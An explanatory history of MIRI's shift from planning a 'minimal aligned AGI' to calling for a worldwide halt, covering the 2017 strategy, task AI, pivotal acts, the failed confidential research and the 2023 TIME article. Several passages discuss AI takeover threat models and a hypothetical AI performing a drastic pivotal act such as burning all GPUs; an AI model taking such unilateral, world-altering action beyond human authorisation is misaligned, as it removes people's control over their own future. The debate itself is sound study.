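# How MIRI moved from building aligned AI to calling for an international halt, 2022–2025

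## MIRI's plan before 2020: a first aligned AI that would stop dangerous ones

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of AI that is smarter than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For most of its history, its staff worked on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Since 2023 they have mainly argued that governments should agree to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI everywhere, with no end date. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director in 2017 and later became its president, did the most to shape both approaches.

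The older plan also ended with someone stopping dangerous AI. The instrument was to be another AI.

### From speeding up AI to aligning it

At its founding, the institute wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so building it sooner could only help. He also feared a war fought with nanotechnology. A later forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, collects his forecasts from the time. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving and expected the war before 2015. In 2000 he thought his institute would build its AI in five to twenty years, probably eight to ten.

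Yudkowsky's early design study, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked whether an advanced AI would be benevolent or malevolent. By about 2003, he had rejected the assumption that intelligence guaranteed morality. Alignment, which he then called the Friendly AI problem, became the institute's main subject.

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI put most of its effort into building a community around careful reasoning and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or to its whole future. This was more a search for researchers and donors than a political campaign, because Yudkowsky thought strategies that a small group could carry out were ordinarily more plausible. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) contrasted these "local" strategies, which need a small group with enough money and talent, with "majoritarian" ones, which need a movement that grows until it defeats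 its opponents in public policy. He acknowledged that majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but wrote that they take enormous effort and a good deal of luck, and that history books mostly record the successes.

In 2013 the institute took its present name, dropped most of its outreach and turned to mathematics. The programme, later called Agent Foundations, studied questions such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, or how it can trust a successor smarter than itself. Nobody knew what design the first powerful AI would have, but MIRI argued in the agenda excerpted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* that early theoretical work would still make an aligned system easier to design later.

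In October 2013 Yudkowsky discussed who should build that system with the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he started from the view that MIRI should handle the problem because civilization was not doing so. He added that the work did not have to happen at MIRI, as long as the project that did it took the danger seriously. In the mission statement it adopted the same year, MIRI kept open the option of building a smarter-than-human AI itself "as necessary".

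In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, who had argued against the idea since 2004, describes MIRI's plan of about 2013 as one to build a "world-altering Friendly AI". Dai says MIRI gave it up mainly because of new evidence of how hard alignment is. The plan that replaced it gave the first AI a more limited job but still required it to be almost as powerful.

### The 2017 chain of reasoning

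MIRI gave the fullest public account of the new plan in a fundraising appeal, *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser* (2017). Its authors started from the outcome they wanted, asked what would most likely have brought it about, and repeated the question until they reached something a person could do now. In outline:

1. The aim is a good long-run future. People can say very little with confidence about what that would be, and anyone who hurries to lock in one version of it will probably make catastrophic mistakes.
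2. Humanity therefore needs a stable period, in which people can improve their judgment and solve alignment for fully autonomous AI.
3. Before that can begin, the acute risk period has to end. This is the time during which someone could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it.
4. Ending it takes some technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest source of such a technology, soon enough to matter, is artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. It would automate a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
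6. Somebody must therefore build a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities those tasks require.
7. For that to go well, a well-run project needs a large enough technical lead to spend time on safety, and its developers need to understand what each part of their system is doing and why.
8. Developers will have that understanding only if leading researchers deliberately steer toward designs that are easy to understand and align. MIRI did not expect most other designs to be fixable afterwards without delays of several years.

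MIRI itself worked on the last step. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, MIRI staff member Rob Bensinger explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well. Some readers had taken it for MIRI's organisational plan and thought MIRI was trying to develop AGI, but its own part was to help future developers choose better designs. Bensinger also corrected the misreading of "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned". He said developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also keep its abilities few, because each further ability is one more thing to align and one more way to fail. They also should not count on the system staying weak. In his view, a good design never searches for solutions to problems its makers do not want solved, and it fails safely if it turns out much smarter than they intended.

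The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period, so its main hope for preventing a disaster from AGI was AGI itself. The steps do not include a treaty. In a footnote, MIRI acknowledged that there were other, less likely paths to a good outcome that deserved some resources, but it did not name them.

MIRI openly acknowledged a problem with the seventh step, which was that it believed no existing project met all the conditions, though it saw ways that one might. A project had to have strong operational security, the ability to keep its research closed, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, enough resources, a heavy emphasis on alignment, and what MIRI calls a security mindset, the habit of distrusting any design whose safety one cannot explain. Bensinger explained that "trustworthy command"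 meant, among other things, that non-technical bosses would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code or abandon the project.

MIRI thought the most probable good future depended on an organisation that did not exist building a machine that nobody knew how to build. The reasoning could still be sound, since even the most likely route to a good future can be very unlikely. But MIRI was slow to publish the longer explanation it had promised. When a reader asked for it, Bensinger replied that the topics were sensitive and that staff had repeatedly failed to word their thoughts in a way they felt comfortable publishing. Yudkowsky's long 2017 essay on the conditions a project must meet, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, was not published until 2022.

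### Task AI

The system in steps five and six is a task AI, a powerful AI built to carry out one limited job. The opposite is a "Sovereign", an AI that acts on its own to pursue long-term goals and so, in effect, runs the future. Yudkowsky's earlier Friendly AI was a Sovereign.

*Task AGI*, a wiki page on the idea, gives four reasons to prefer a task AI to a Sovereign. A task AI can stop and ask its users what they meant. Its makers can limit its power to what the job needs, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The job has an end, so the AI gains nothing by putting ever more effort into it. And describing one job safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, should be easier than describing everything that people value. The page still calls the problem "insanely difficult", down from "impossibly difficult".

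The drawback of a task AI is moral hazard. The makers of a Sovereign could abuse their position mainly while building it, but the users of a task AI would be tempted for as long as they held such an obedient and enormously powerful tool. The 2017 appeal stressed trustworthy command and the common good because the plan depended on people not misusing the AI, as well as on the AI itself being safe.

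### What counts as a pivotal act

MIRI calls this job a pivotal act. Yudkowsky developed the term for Arbital, a wiki he used for background reading on alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, since about 2021, researchers have used the term for an action that secures a good outcome or makes one far more likely. Before that, "pivotal" could also describe a catastrophe.

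The definition is deliberately narrow, because a looser one would let almost any research qualify, and people would drift toward work that academics would have done anyway. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher who wants a grant can choose a topic that is feasible to write a paper on, such as self-driving trucks and unemployment, and then argue that it is relevant because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Even if every link is real, economic growth has so many other inputs that this one has almost no effect on human survival. Yudkowsky calls this a bait and switch, because the researcher gets the funder's attention by invoking human extinction and then spends the money on studying trucks.

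The main positive example is the uploading of fifty researchers. In this example, a task AI cannot model human minds in any detail but can design advanced machinery. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as accurate simulations at high speed. They then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that the researchers experience 27 years in each ordinary day. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, so the upload alone does not save anyone. But success no longer depends on racing the rest of the world at equal speed, because they have practically unlimited time to check their work. The upload also differs from adding one more paper to a large body of research, because nobody else would have supplied it.

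Yudkowsky also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, AIs substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Red aces are good for humanity and black ones are fatal. The other cards are lesser systems such as chess programs and voice assistants. In a shuffled deck any ace is equally likely to come first, so the chance of a good outcome is the share of aces that are red. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues after it, and uploading the researchers is meant to be such a card. A card that slows the deal by 1% is not pivotal, because the share is still 10% when the first ace arrives. Adding or removing ordinary cards doesn't change that share either. Even a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is not pivotal, though Yudkowsky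 calls it highly desirable.

Another card, a joker, permanently prevents any ace from being drawn. Yudkowsky considers it enormously significant but "not necessarily good", because it rules out the red aces as well as the black.

His short list of candidates includes making people qualitatively smarter than the smartest people now alive, and building a task AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, even if only temporarily. His best-known example of such an AI is one that burns all GPUs, the chips that other AI runs on. The list does not include curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis, or making a billion dollars on the stock market. The borderline cases include a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies, which is the closest the page comes to a political solution.

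Some researchers object to the term "pivotal act" because it may mislead people into looking for heroic interventions. A nuclear power plant is safe because engineers have built many layers of defence into it, and very little of that safety comes from any one heroic intervention. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) proposed an alternative, the pivotal process, in which many actors reach the same safety through distributed efforts and none of them performs a single decisive act. For example, it would be a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of a worldwide system for shutting down rogue AI, but a pivotal act if one institution imposed the whole system on the world.

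### The confidential programme, 2017–2020

MIRI's own contribution, the search for AI designs that people could understand and align, changed in 2017. In April, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff now expected AGI sooner than before, partly because contemporary methods had met surprisingly few obstacles on the way to AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players. MIRI still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035, but shorter timelines favoured research that could produce results quickly.

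The same post includes Soares's ratings of MIRI's progress in five areas, from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics, was grouped with a related topic and scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Value specification, which concerns giving an AI the right goals, scored 1 in 2015 and 2 in 2016. Error tolerance scored 1 in both years. MIRI had made the most progress on mathematics that was further from the question of how to make an AI do what its makers want. Soares predicted that value specification and error tolerance would each score 1 in 2017.

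MIRI began hiring software engineers, aiming to add about ten research staff in two years, and the December appeal raised $2.5 million from 358 donors. A year later, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) partly explained the engineers' work. It described an attempt to find new foundations for optimization that would be as broadly useful as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI, adjusts a system's internal numbers little by little until the system performs well, but leaves the developers with no account of how the result works. MIRI was not trying to beat it on speed or cost. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical logic, and used it to test their intuitions.

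Soares called the goal "deconfusion", which he explained as becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which the best mathematicians of 1700 could not reason about coherently. An ordinary student now can, because Georg Cantor and others have since worked out the concepts. Soares believed that ideas like "optimization" and "aiming" were still as confused as infinity was in 1700, and that developers could reach AGI by trial and error without ever clarifying them.

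MIRI would keep most of this work private unless someone specifically decided to release it. Soares mainly worried that a good theory of alignment might help people build dangerous AI faster, and that nobody could tell in advance whether it would. A result might be harmless to publish if it resembled interval arithmetic, a way of computing that tracks rounding errors and makes nothing run faster. But it might instead resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering the methods that can. He also had a more practical reason for secrecy, which was that MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, and reported thinking more freely when their work was private.

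Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone, because plenty of people concerned about AGI already did outreach and MIRI's advantage lay in research. He also did not want AI stopped permanently. In a footnote, he called a future in which humanity never builds AGI a tragedy comparable to one in which AGI wipes humanity out.

He expected secrecy to make recruiting harder, limit criticism from outside scientists, and make it difficult for prospective donors to tell whether the work deserved their money. Donors had little evidence to judge it by until December 2020, when Soares reported that the programme had largely failed.

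## 2020–2022: the research fails, and a worldwide halt is still judged hopeless

The confidential programme looked for a way to build powerful AI without gradient descent, on foundations that would let developers understand and align it. At the end of 2019, MIRI still thought progress was steady, though it found the concrete results disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the programme had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep giving it most of their effort.

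Soares was unsure why the research had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. A better team could redo a badly run project but could not do much with a wrong theory. Soares still had some hope for the theory. A few researchers stayed to try to save the programme, while others left or moved on to different experiments.

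MIRI gave up on its research partly because progress was too slow. Soares thought the alignment field had a deadline, and that a project too slow to meet it was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed. In 2021 he put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%, and said he would not be greatly shocked to learn that some group was already on the brink of it.

MIRI had received about $6.4 million from donors earlier in 2020, so money was not the problem. It skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it had no settled plan to offer them. The options it was considering were all kinds of alignment research: housing a wider range of research, committing to an entirely new approach, or carrying its old ideas forward in another form. The failure had not made its leaders more hopeful about other people's proposals, and they said their next work would probably not resemble what was popular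 elsewhere.

By mid-2022 MIRI had still not found a research direction it wanted to pursue. Bensinger said MIRI hoped hundreds of people would try hundreds of different approaches, so that the field could move to whichever worked best. MIRI would hire anyone whose idea had a "shred of hope", or help them find funding. He complained that nearly everyone in the field was assuming away the hard parts of the problem.

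### Yudkowsky's 2021 discussion

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from anonymous invited participants in an online chat. One asked whether his outlook was so grim because of technical difficulties or because people could not coordinate. He said the difficulties were technical. Even if a handful of projects or major governments cooperated perfectly, he said, somebody else would build AGI and kill everyone three months to two years later, unless the governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

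A participant objected that this sounded like a coordination problem after all, since humanity as a whole could decide not to build AGI. Yudkowsky had written fiction about a world that did something similar, shutting down all progress in its computing industry and making powerful computers only at a single hidden base. But he replied that Earth "was never going to go down that route". He considered the problem technical given any degree of coordination he found remotely plausible.

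His answer therefore depended on a political forecast. He did not dispute that a sufficiently united humanity could avoid the danger, but he had already ruled out a political solution. That left only alignment, so he called the obstacle technical. Someone who thought a political solution was more likely could accept everything he said about AI and still choose a different plan.

Another participant suggested stirring up public fear to make this kind of research difficult everywhere. Yudkowsky asked what the delay would be for. He argued that a delay of three months, or even two years, would use up a great deal of goodwill and everyone would still die. If someone did find a way to align AI, he added, a frightened public might prevent any project from using it. He also expected officials to turn the fear into an argument that their own country had to get AGI first. The participant pointed out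 that public opposition had slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky considered that a bad precedent, because the public had rejected good and bad uses alike and driven the science into other countries.

He wanted more secrecy inside the leading labs instead. Researchers earn status and higher salaries by publishing, but each publication brings AGI closer for everyone. He wanted DeepMind, Google's AI lab, to let its staff keep their results within small closed groups without losing pay or promotions. The secrecy would have to start early, because by the time AGI was obviously near, competitors would already have most of what they needed. Even then, a single leak could be fatal. In one of his scenarios, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each steal an AGI's code, and everyone dies because France gives it to three French companies, even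 though China and Russia decide not to run it.

Before the transcript came out, Critch reminded Yudkowsky that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible will not try. Yudkowsky added a preface saying that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, but that he was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them. He still thought they should cooperate, since it was better for the world to end a year later than immediately.

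### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on a forum that MIRI had a new strategy called "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard to, so people should concentrate on helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether this is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!"

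Many readers could not tell how much of the post Yudkowsky meant. In a reply that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger explained that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes, and that the rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's views. Bensinger added that a low estimate of humanity's chances is not a strategy, and that MIRI did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity.

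Yudkowsky defined a unit of dignity based on the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling earns one point. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one point, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% earns about 0.06, even though the second increase is ten times as large in percentage points. Yudkowsky recommended the scale largely for emotional reasons. It gave people who thought the situation nearly hopeless something they could still achieve, and it left them ready to use any unexpected good news.

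He did not think persuading the leading labs would change the outcome. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook AI Research would destroy the world about a year later. He also told readers not to respond with anything extreme or unethical, because no such act would save the world.

Some of MIRI's staff were less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. In a survey Bensinger had run a year earlier, five of its researchers put the probability of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Bensinger cautioned that so few answers might not be representative. He also said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. Its leaders had become less sure what to work on and more inclined to think that candid public discussion would help.

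Some people shared the pessimism but disliked the slogan. Jeffrey Ladish replied with *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, a player's "outs" are the cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one. Ladish was willing to assume that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but he found the talk of dignity depressing and thought it would make improving those odds harder.

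A more practical complaint was that MIRI had left other people without advice. It dismissed most alignment research but did not tell the researchers to stop, and one reader told Bensinger that some of them felt "hung out to dry". *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, another post from that April, conceded that MIRI might be right to continue with alignment because it was good at that, but argued that it could have told everyone else to do something different and had not.

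### Why restraint by the leaders would not be enough

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for expecting catastrophe published in June 2022, Yudkowsky argued that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker groups with less and less of the world's computing power.

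This puts a time limit on alignment. The powerful developers could postpone the limit by all holding back together, but removing it would require progress in both hardware and software to come to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". In 2022, Yudkowsky meant this as a reason not to rely on restraint, but it also describes what a worldwide halt would have to achieve.

A calculation shows why both halts are necessary. The numbers are illustrative, not Yudkowsky's. Suppose that each year better chips give 1.33 times as much computing for the same money, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a dangerous AI to a third. Together they make the AI about four times cheaper every year. Suppose also that the leader can just afford to build one, and that a weaker group has a thousandth of the leader's compute. If the weaker group's budget stays the same, it has to wait until the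 cost has fallen a thousandfold.

In general, if the weaker group has 1/R of the leader's compute, and the cost falls each year by a factor of h from hardware and a from algorithms, the wait in years is

ln R ÷ ln(h × a).

With R = 1,000, h = 1.33 and a = 3, that is about five years. Freezing hardware sets h to 1, and freezing algorithms sets a to 1.

| What the world freezes | Yearly fall in cost | Wait with 1/1,000 of the leader's compute | Wait with 1/1,000,000 |
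|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4-fold | 5 years | 10 years |
| Hardware only | 3-fold | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| Algorithms only | 1.33-fold | 24 years | 48 years |
| Both | None | No limit | No limit |

If the leading companies only agree not to build the AI, the first row still applies, and the weaker group is ready in five years. A treaty that also stopped all improvement in chips would add only a little over a year. On these numbers, stopping progress in algorithms would help far more, but governments would find it much harder to enforce, because one person with an idea and a modest computer can come up with a better algorithm, while advanced chips come from a few large factories.

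Partial success would still be worthwhile. If governments froze hardware and slowed algorithmic improvement from 3-fold to 1.5-fold each year, the AI would still arrive in about 17 years, and people would need to use that time to solve alignment or find another way to avoid the danger.

Even the last row of the table depends on the weaker group never acquiring more chips. If that group doubled its stock every year, it would close a thousandfold gap in ten years without any progress in technology. A lasting halt would therefore also have to limit how much computing power anyone could collect. If many groups already had enough computing power for a dangerous AI, this limit would come too late, and someone would have to take chips away or keep them under guard.

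The calculation is probably too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that algorithms will improve just as fast after the leading labs hold back. If those labs make most of the improvements and stop doing research, progress will slow for everyone else too. The slowdown would be smaller if the improvements came mostly from thousands of scattered researchers.

Yudkowsky still thought the way out was to use an aligned AI to carry out a pivotal act while only one or a few groups had AGI. He would accept even an AI that did this with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The task had to be enormous, because anything a weak and harmless AI could do would leave other developers, such as Facebook, free to destroy the world soon afterwards.

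He called burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power required, and said he did not actually advocate it. He thought people could not do anything comparable without AI, because the developers they needed to stop did not want to be stopped and were about as capable as they were. An AI would have to be more capable than both groups. This part of the argument assumes that the other developers keep refusing to stop. If enough of them agreed to, governments might be able to stop the rest without any AI.

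### The early advocates of slowing down

Some people were already arguing for this route. In April 2022, a forum user called lc proposed an "actually pessimistic containment strategy", arguing that anyone who expected AGI to kill everybody should be trying to persuade the leading researchers to stop building it. In the post, lc compared this with Israel's campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, though lc was proposing persuasion. lc had already tried to persuade members of EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source AI.

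lc disagreed with Yudkowsky about where progress came from. In lc's view, the big advances of the past decade had come mostly from research and spending at a few companies, and much less from cheaper chips. That would make the leaders' restraint worth a great deal more than the first row of the table suggests.

Several readers objected that the plan would first remove the researchers most worried about safety, leaving the field to those who cared least. lc answered that these researchers' concern was of little use if they were speeding up AGI anyway, and that people who were persuaded but kept their jobs could still push their companies toward safety.

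Commenters also explained why so few people had proposed this before. Some said the subject had felt almost taboo. One had long argued against calling for bans because AI had no independent experts comparable to climate scientists. Limiting fossil fuels would be much harder, this commenter wrote, if the only recognised experts on their dangers worked for oil companies. It had therefore seemed wiser to win over the AI industry than to antagonise it. The commenter had since changed their mind, partly because AGI now seemed likely around 2030 instead of 2040.

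In another forum discussion that year, one participant read Yudkowsky as giving alignment no chance of success, and thought a serious attempt at regulation had better than even odds. AGI might cost more than a billion dollars to build, in which case governments would have fewer than 20 Western companies to watch. Sceptics asked what the law would forbid. A government office could read every program before anyone ran it, but it would need staff who could recognise dangerous code. They also pointed to the US moratorium on funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. By one participant's account, officials decided that a leading virologist's experiments fell outside the definition and kept funding them.

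One contributor suggested regulating hardware, since rules about software would fail if chips eventually became powerful enough for anyone to build AGI in a basement. Governments could have the few advanced chip factories stop improving their products or return to an earlier, safer level. The investor Jaan Tallinn had suggested limiting computing power per square kilometre. These proposals addressed the more easily enforced part of Yudkowsky's condition, but the algorithms would continue to improve.

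In December, Katja Grace (2022) made the best-known case for slowing down, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She described two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that seizes the world and destroys humanity. One is to build another machine that seizes the world first and does not destroy humanity. MIRI's 2017 plan was a version of this. The other is to try to prevent anyone from building such machines, at least until people know how dangerous they are. Grace did not rule out the first response, but thought the second was so basic and obvious that people should at least consider it.

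Grace had spent months hearing reasons not to try to slow AI. In a tweet that the forum user peterhartree (2022) reposted, she joked that people had "like eighteen reasons" for dismissing the idea out of hand, and said she disputed them. She also thought that people concerned about AI treated an enormous technical difficulty as a reason for an enormous effort, but an enormous political difficulty as a reason not to try. She thought it far from clear that slowing AI was harder than making a world-conquering machine safe before anyone else built a dangerous one.

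Grace's comparison applies to Yudkowsky's position in 2021. He had dismissed a halt because it would take an implausible amount of coordination, but he also considered alignment nearly hopeless. That a halt was unlikely therefore did not settle which of the two deserved more effort.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a different problem. Computing power would continue to accumulate during a slowdown, so when development resumed, a misaligned AI would have much more hardware available and could take over more easily. Freezing hardware as well as algorithms would largely avoid this, but most of the measures people proposed in 2022 were much weaker.

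### MIRI's answer in early 2023

MIRI's leaders did not oppose slowing down. In a forum exchange in early 2023, Bensinger quoted a summary of Soares's views. According to the summary, Soares thought the world should ideally take a break from work that brought AGI closer until people understood alignment better. He wanted DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading labs to "hit the pause button" on capabilities work (research that makes AI more powerful), or at least to stop publishing it. He thought a single lab could do some good even if no others followed.

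But the summary also said that a worldwide break "isn't available to us". The person Bensinger was arguing with wanted MIRI to call for a moratorium anyway, saying it could publish a short statement with little effort and continue its research. If MIRI really thought humanity had almost no chance, the critic could not see why it would not even try. The critic also worried that calling a moratorium impossible would discourage others from working toward one.

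Bensinger replied that solving alignment was much more realistic than delaying AGI by 50 years. A ten-year delay might be easier than alignment, but it would only help if people solved alignment in that time, and after ten years in the field he had learned how little intellectual progress a decade can bring. He said humanity had never accomplished a political task remotely as difficult as enforcing a global ban for 50 years. Nobody could define AGI precisely or say how much compute it needed, so a ban would have to cover a great deal of other technology to be safe. He was more hopeful about alignment partly because so little was known about it that it could still turn out to be easier than anyone expected, whereas a long delay was plainly difficult.

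The critic thought even a ten-year delay would be worth a great deal, because by then people might have a plan for alignment or know that it was impossible. The critic also pointed out that countries had avoided nuclear war and established strong taboos against some kinds of genetic engineering. Bensinger agreed that such a delay would be valuable. He expected MIRI to publicly support a sufficiently realistic proposal if someone sent one, but alignment remained the priority.

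### Wei Dai's criticism

In a 2025 essay on the race to build Friendly AI, Wei Dai argued that MIRI had chosen the wrong plan from the start, and rejected the defence that nobody in 2013 could have known how hard alignment would be. Dai argued that some safety problems are hard even to recognise, so a small team could wrongly believe it had solved them all and build something disastrous. Dai had wanted people to delay AI and use the time to produce more exceptionally intelligent people, for example by embryo selection or cloning, to work on alignment.

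In the comments, Dai extended the criticism to task AI. Dai argued that because Yudkowsky had already abandoned two ideas, first the rush to build AI and then the Friendly AI that would run the future, people should have suspected that the third was seriously wrong too, instead of waiting to find out. One researcher, who had spent years working toward a task AI, replied that it was a bad plan only because it was so difficult, and that it might be right to build one if someone produced a convincing design that survived thorough examination. The researcher compared this to cryptography, where experts can know when a system is reasonably secure even though many amateurs are wrongly confident in codes they have invented.

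The comparison does not fully answer Dai. Cryptographers publish their systems and let others attack them for years before anyone relies on them. By Yudkowsky's own account, a sufficiently powerful AI has to work on the first critical try, and MIRI had kept most of its recent research away from outside critics.

Dai also asked how the same researcher could defend the old plan after signing a public statement against developing superintelligence. The researcher thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. MIRI's plan rested on essentially the same reasoning, which depends on how confident people are that other developers can't be stopped.

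Others in the debate asked why MIRI had taken so long to support a halt. One of them had searched for earlier calls for a pause and found very few, starting with an anonymous person's questions to Yudkowsky in 2021, followed by lc's post and Grace's essay in 2022. By that count, MIRI was only a year or two behind the first advocates when Yudkowsky publicly called for a halt in March 2023. But Dai had urged people to delay AI well before any of them, and Yudkowsky had considered a worldwide shutdown in 2021 and dismissed it in a few sentences.

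## 2023: the TIME article and the public case for a halt

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, the following March. Few people connected AI with human extinction, but the number was growing. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* compares two surveys in which people listed three events that could wipe out humanity within a century. About 7% named AI in December 2022 and about 12% in April 2023. By April, at least 80% had heard of ChatGPT.

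Until 2023, MIRI had mostly addressed people who might do technical work. In February 2023 Yudkowsky explained his views at length on Bankless, a podcast for cryptocurrency investors, in an episode called "We're All Gonna Die". MIRI dates its change of strategy to early 2023, and the interview is among the first entries on its list of public appearances since then.

In late March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The letter described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build machines that nobody could understand or reliably control (quoted in Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*). Yudkowsky wrote in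 TIME on 29 March that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

### What Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superintelligence safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could easily take half as long. On that estimate, a six-month pause would make little difference. Researchers would also have to succeed on the first critical try, since nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

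He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable models, with no exemption for governments or militaries. If the United States went first, he argued, China had to see that the Americans were trying to prevent a disaster and not seeking an advantage, and a ban that exempted the Pentagon would suggest the opposite. The only exception he considered was for AIs that solve problems in biology, are never trained on text from the internet, and do not reach the point of talking or planning. He would drop that exception if it complicated the negotiations.

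Yudkowsky also wanted to shut down the large GPU clusters that already existed. He wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and to lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. This partly addresses his 2022 worry about improving algorithms, because developers would be allowed less computing power as algorithms improved.

The cap has to fall quickly, though. If algorithms need a times less compute each year for the same result, a cap that starts at C₀ must after t years stand at

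C(t) = C₀ ÷ aᵗ.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that, for AIs that recognise images, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every nine months, or falls by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. To keep pace with that rate, the cap must fall to a hundredth of its starting level in five years and to a ten-thousandth in ten. A cap that started at what 20,000 chips can do in three months would, ten years later, permit only what two of those chips can do in the same time. A rule that at first concerned a handful of companies would by then concern universities and hobbyists. Progress in algorithms would presumably slow once nobody could run large experiments, so this rate may be too steep, but the cap would still have to keep falling for as long as algorithms improved.

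Yudkowsky wanted countries to make immediate agreements to keep the work from moving abroad, and to track every GPU sold. If intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, the members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

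### The addenda on force

People argued about the airstrike sentence more than anything else in the article. Yudkowsky replied twice on Twitter within two days, and the copy of the article on the forum LessWrong includes both replies as addenda.

In his reply of 30 March, Yudkowsky wrote that every law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot those who try to escape. He said an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He credited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein with teaching him to state such consequences openly, and complained that critics were now punishing him for doing so. He accepted that they could argue the treaty was not worth the force it required. But he said that calling it "violence" confused lawful with unlawful force, and he thought this confusion might encourage actual terrorism. As an example, he described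 a city councillor who enforces bad housing rules. He thinks the rules are wrong and ultimately backed by force, but also that nobody may shoot the councillor.

The next day, Yudkowsky replied to readers who believed he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He had meant a conventional strike on the data centre, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in return. He wanted the allies to accept the risk of retaliation, but he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

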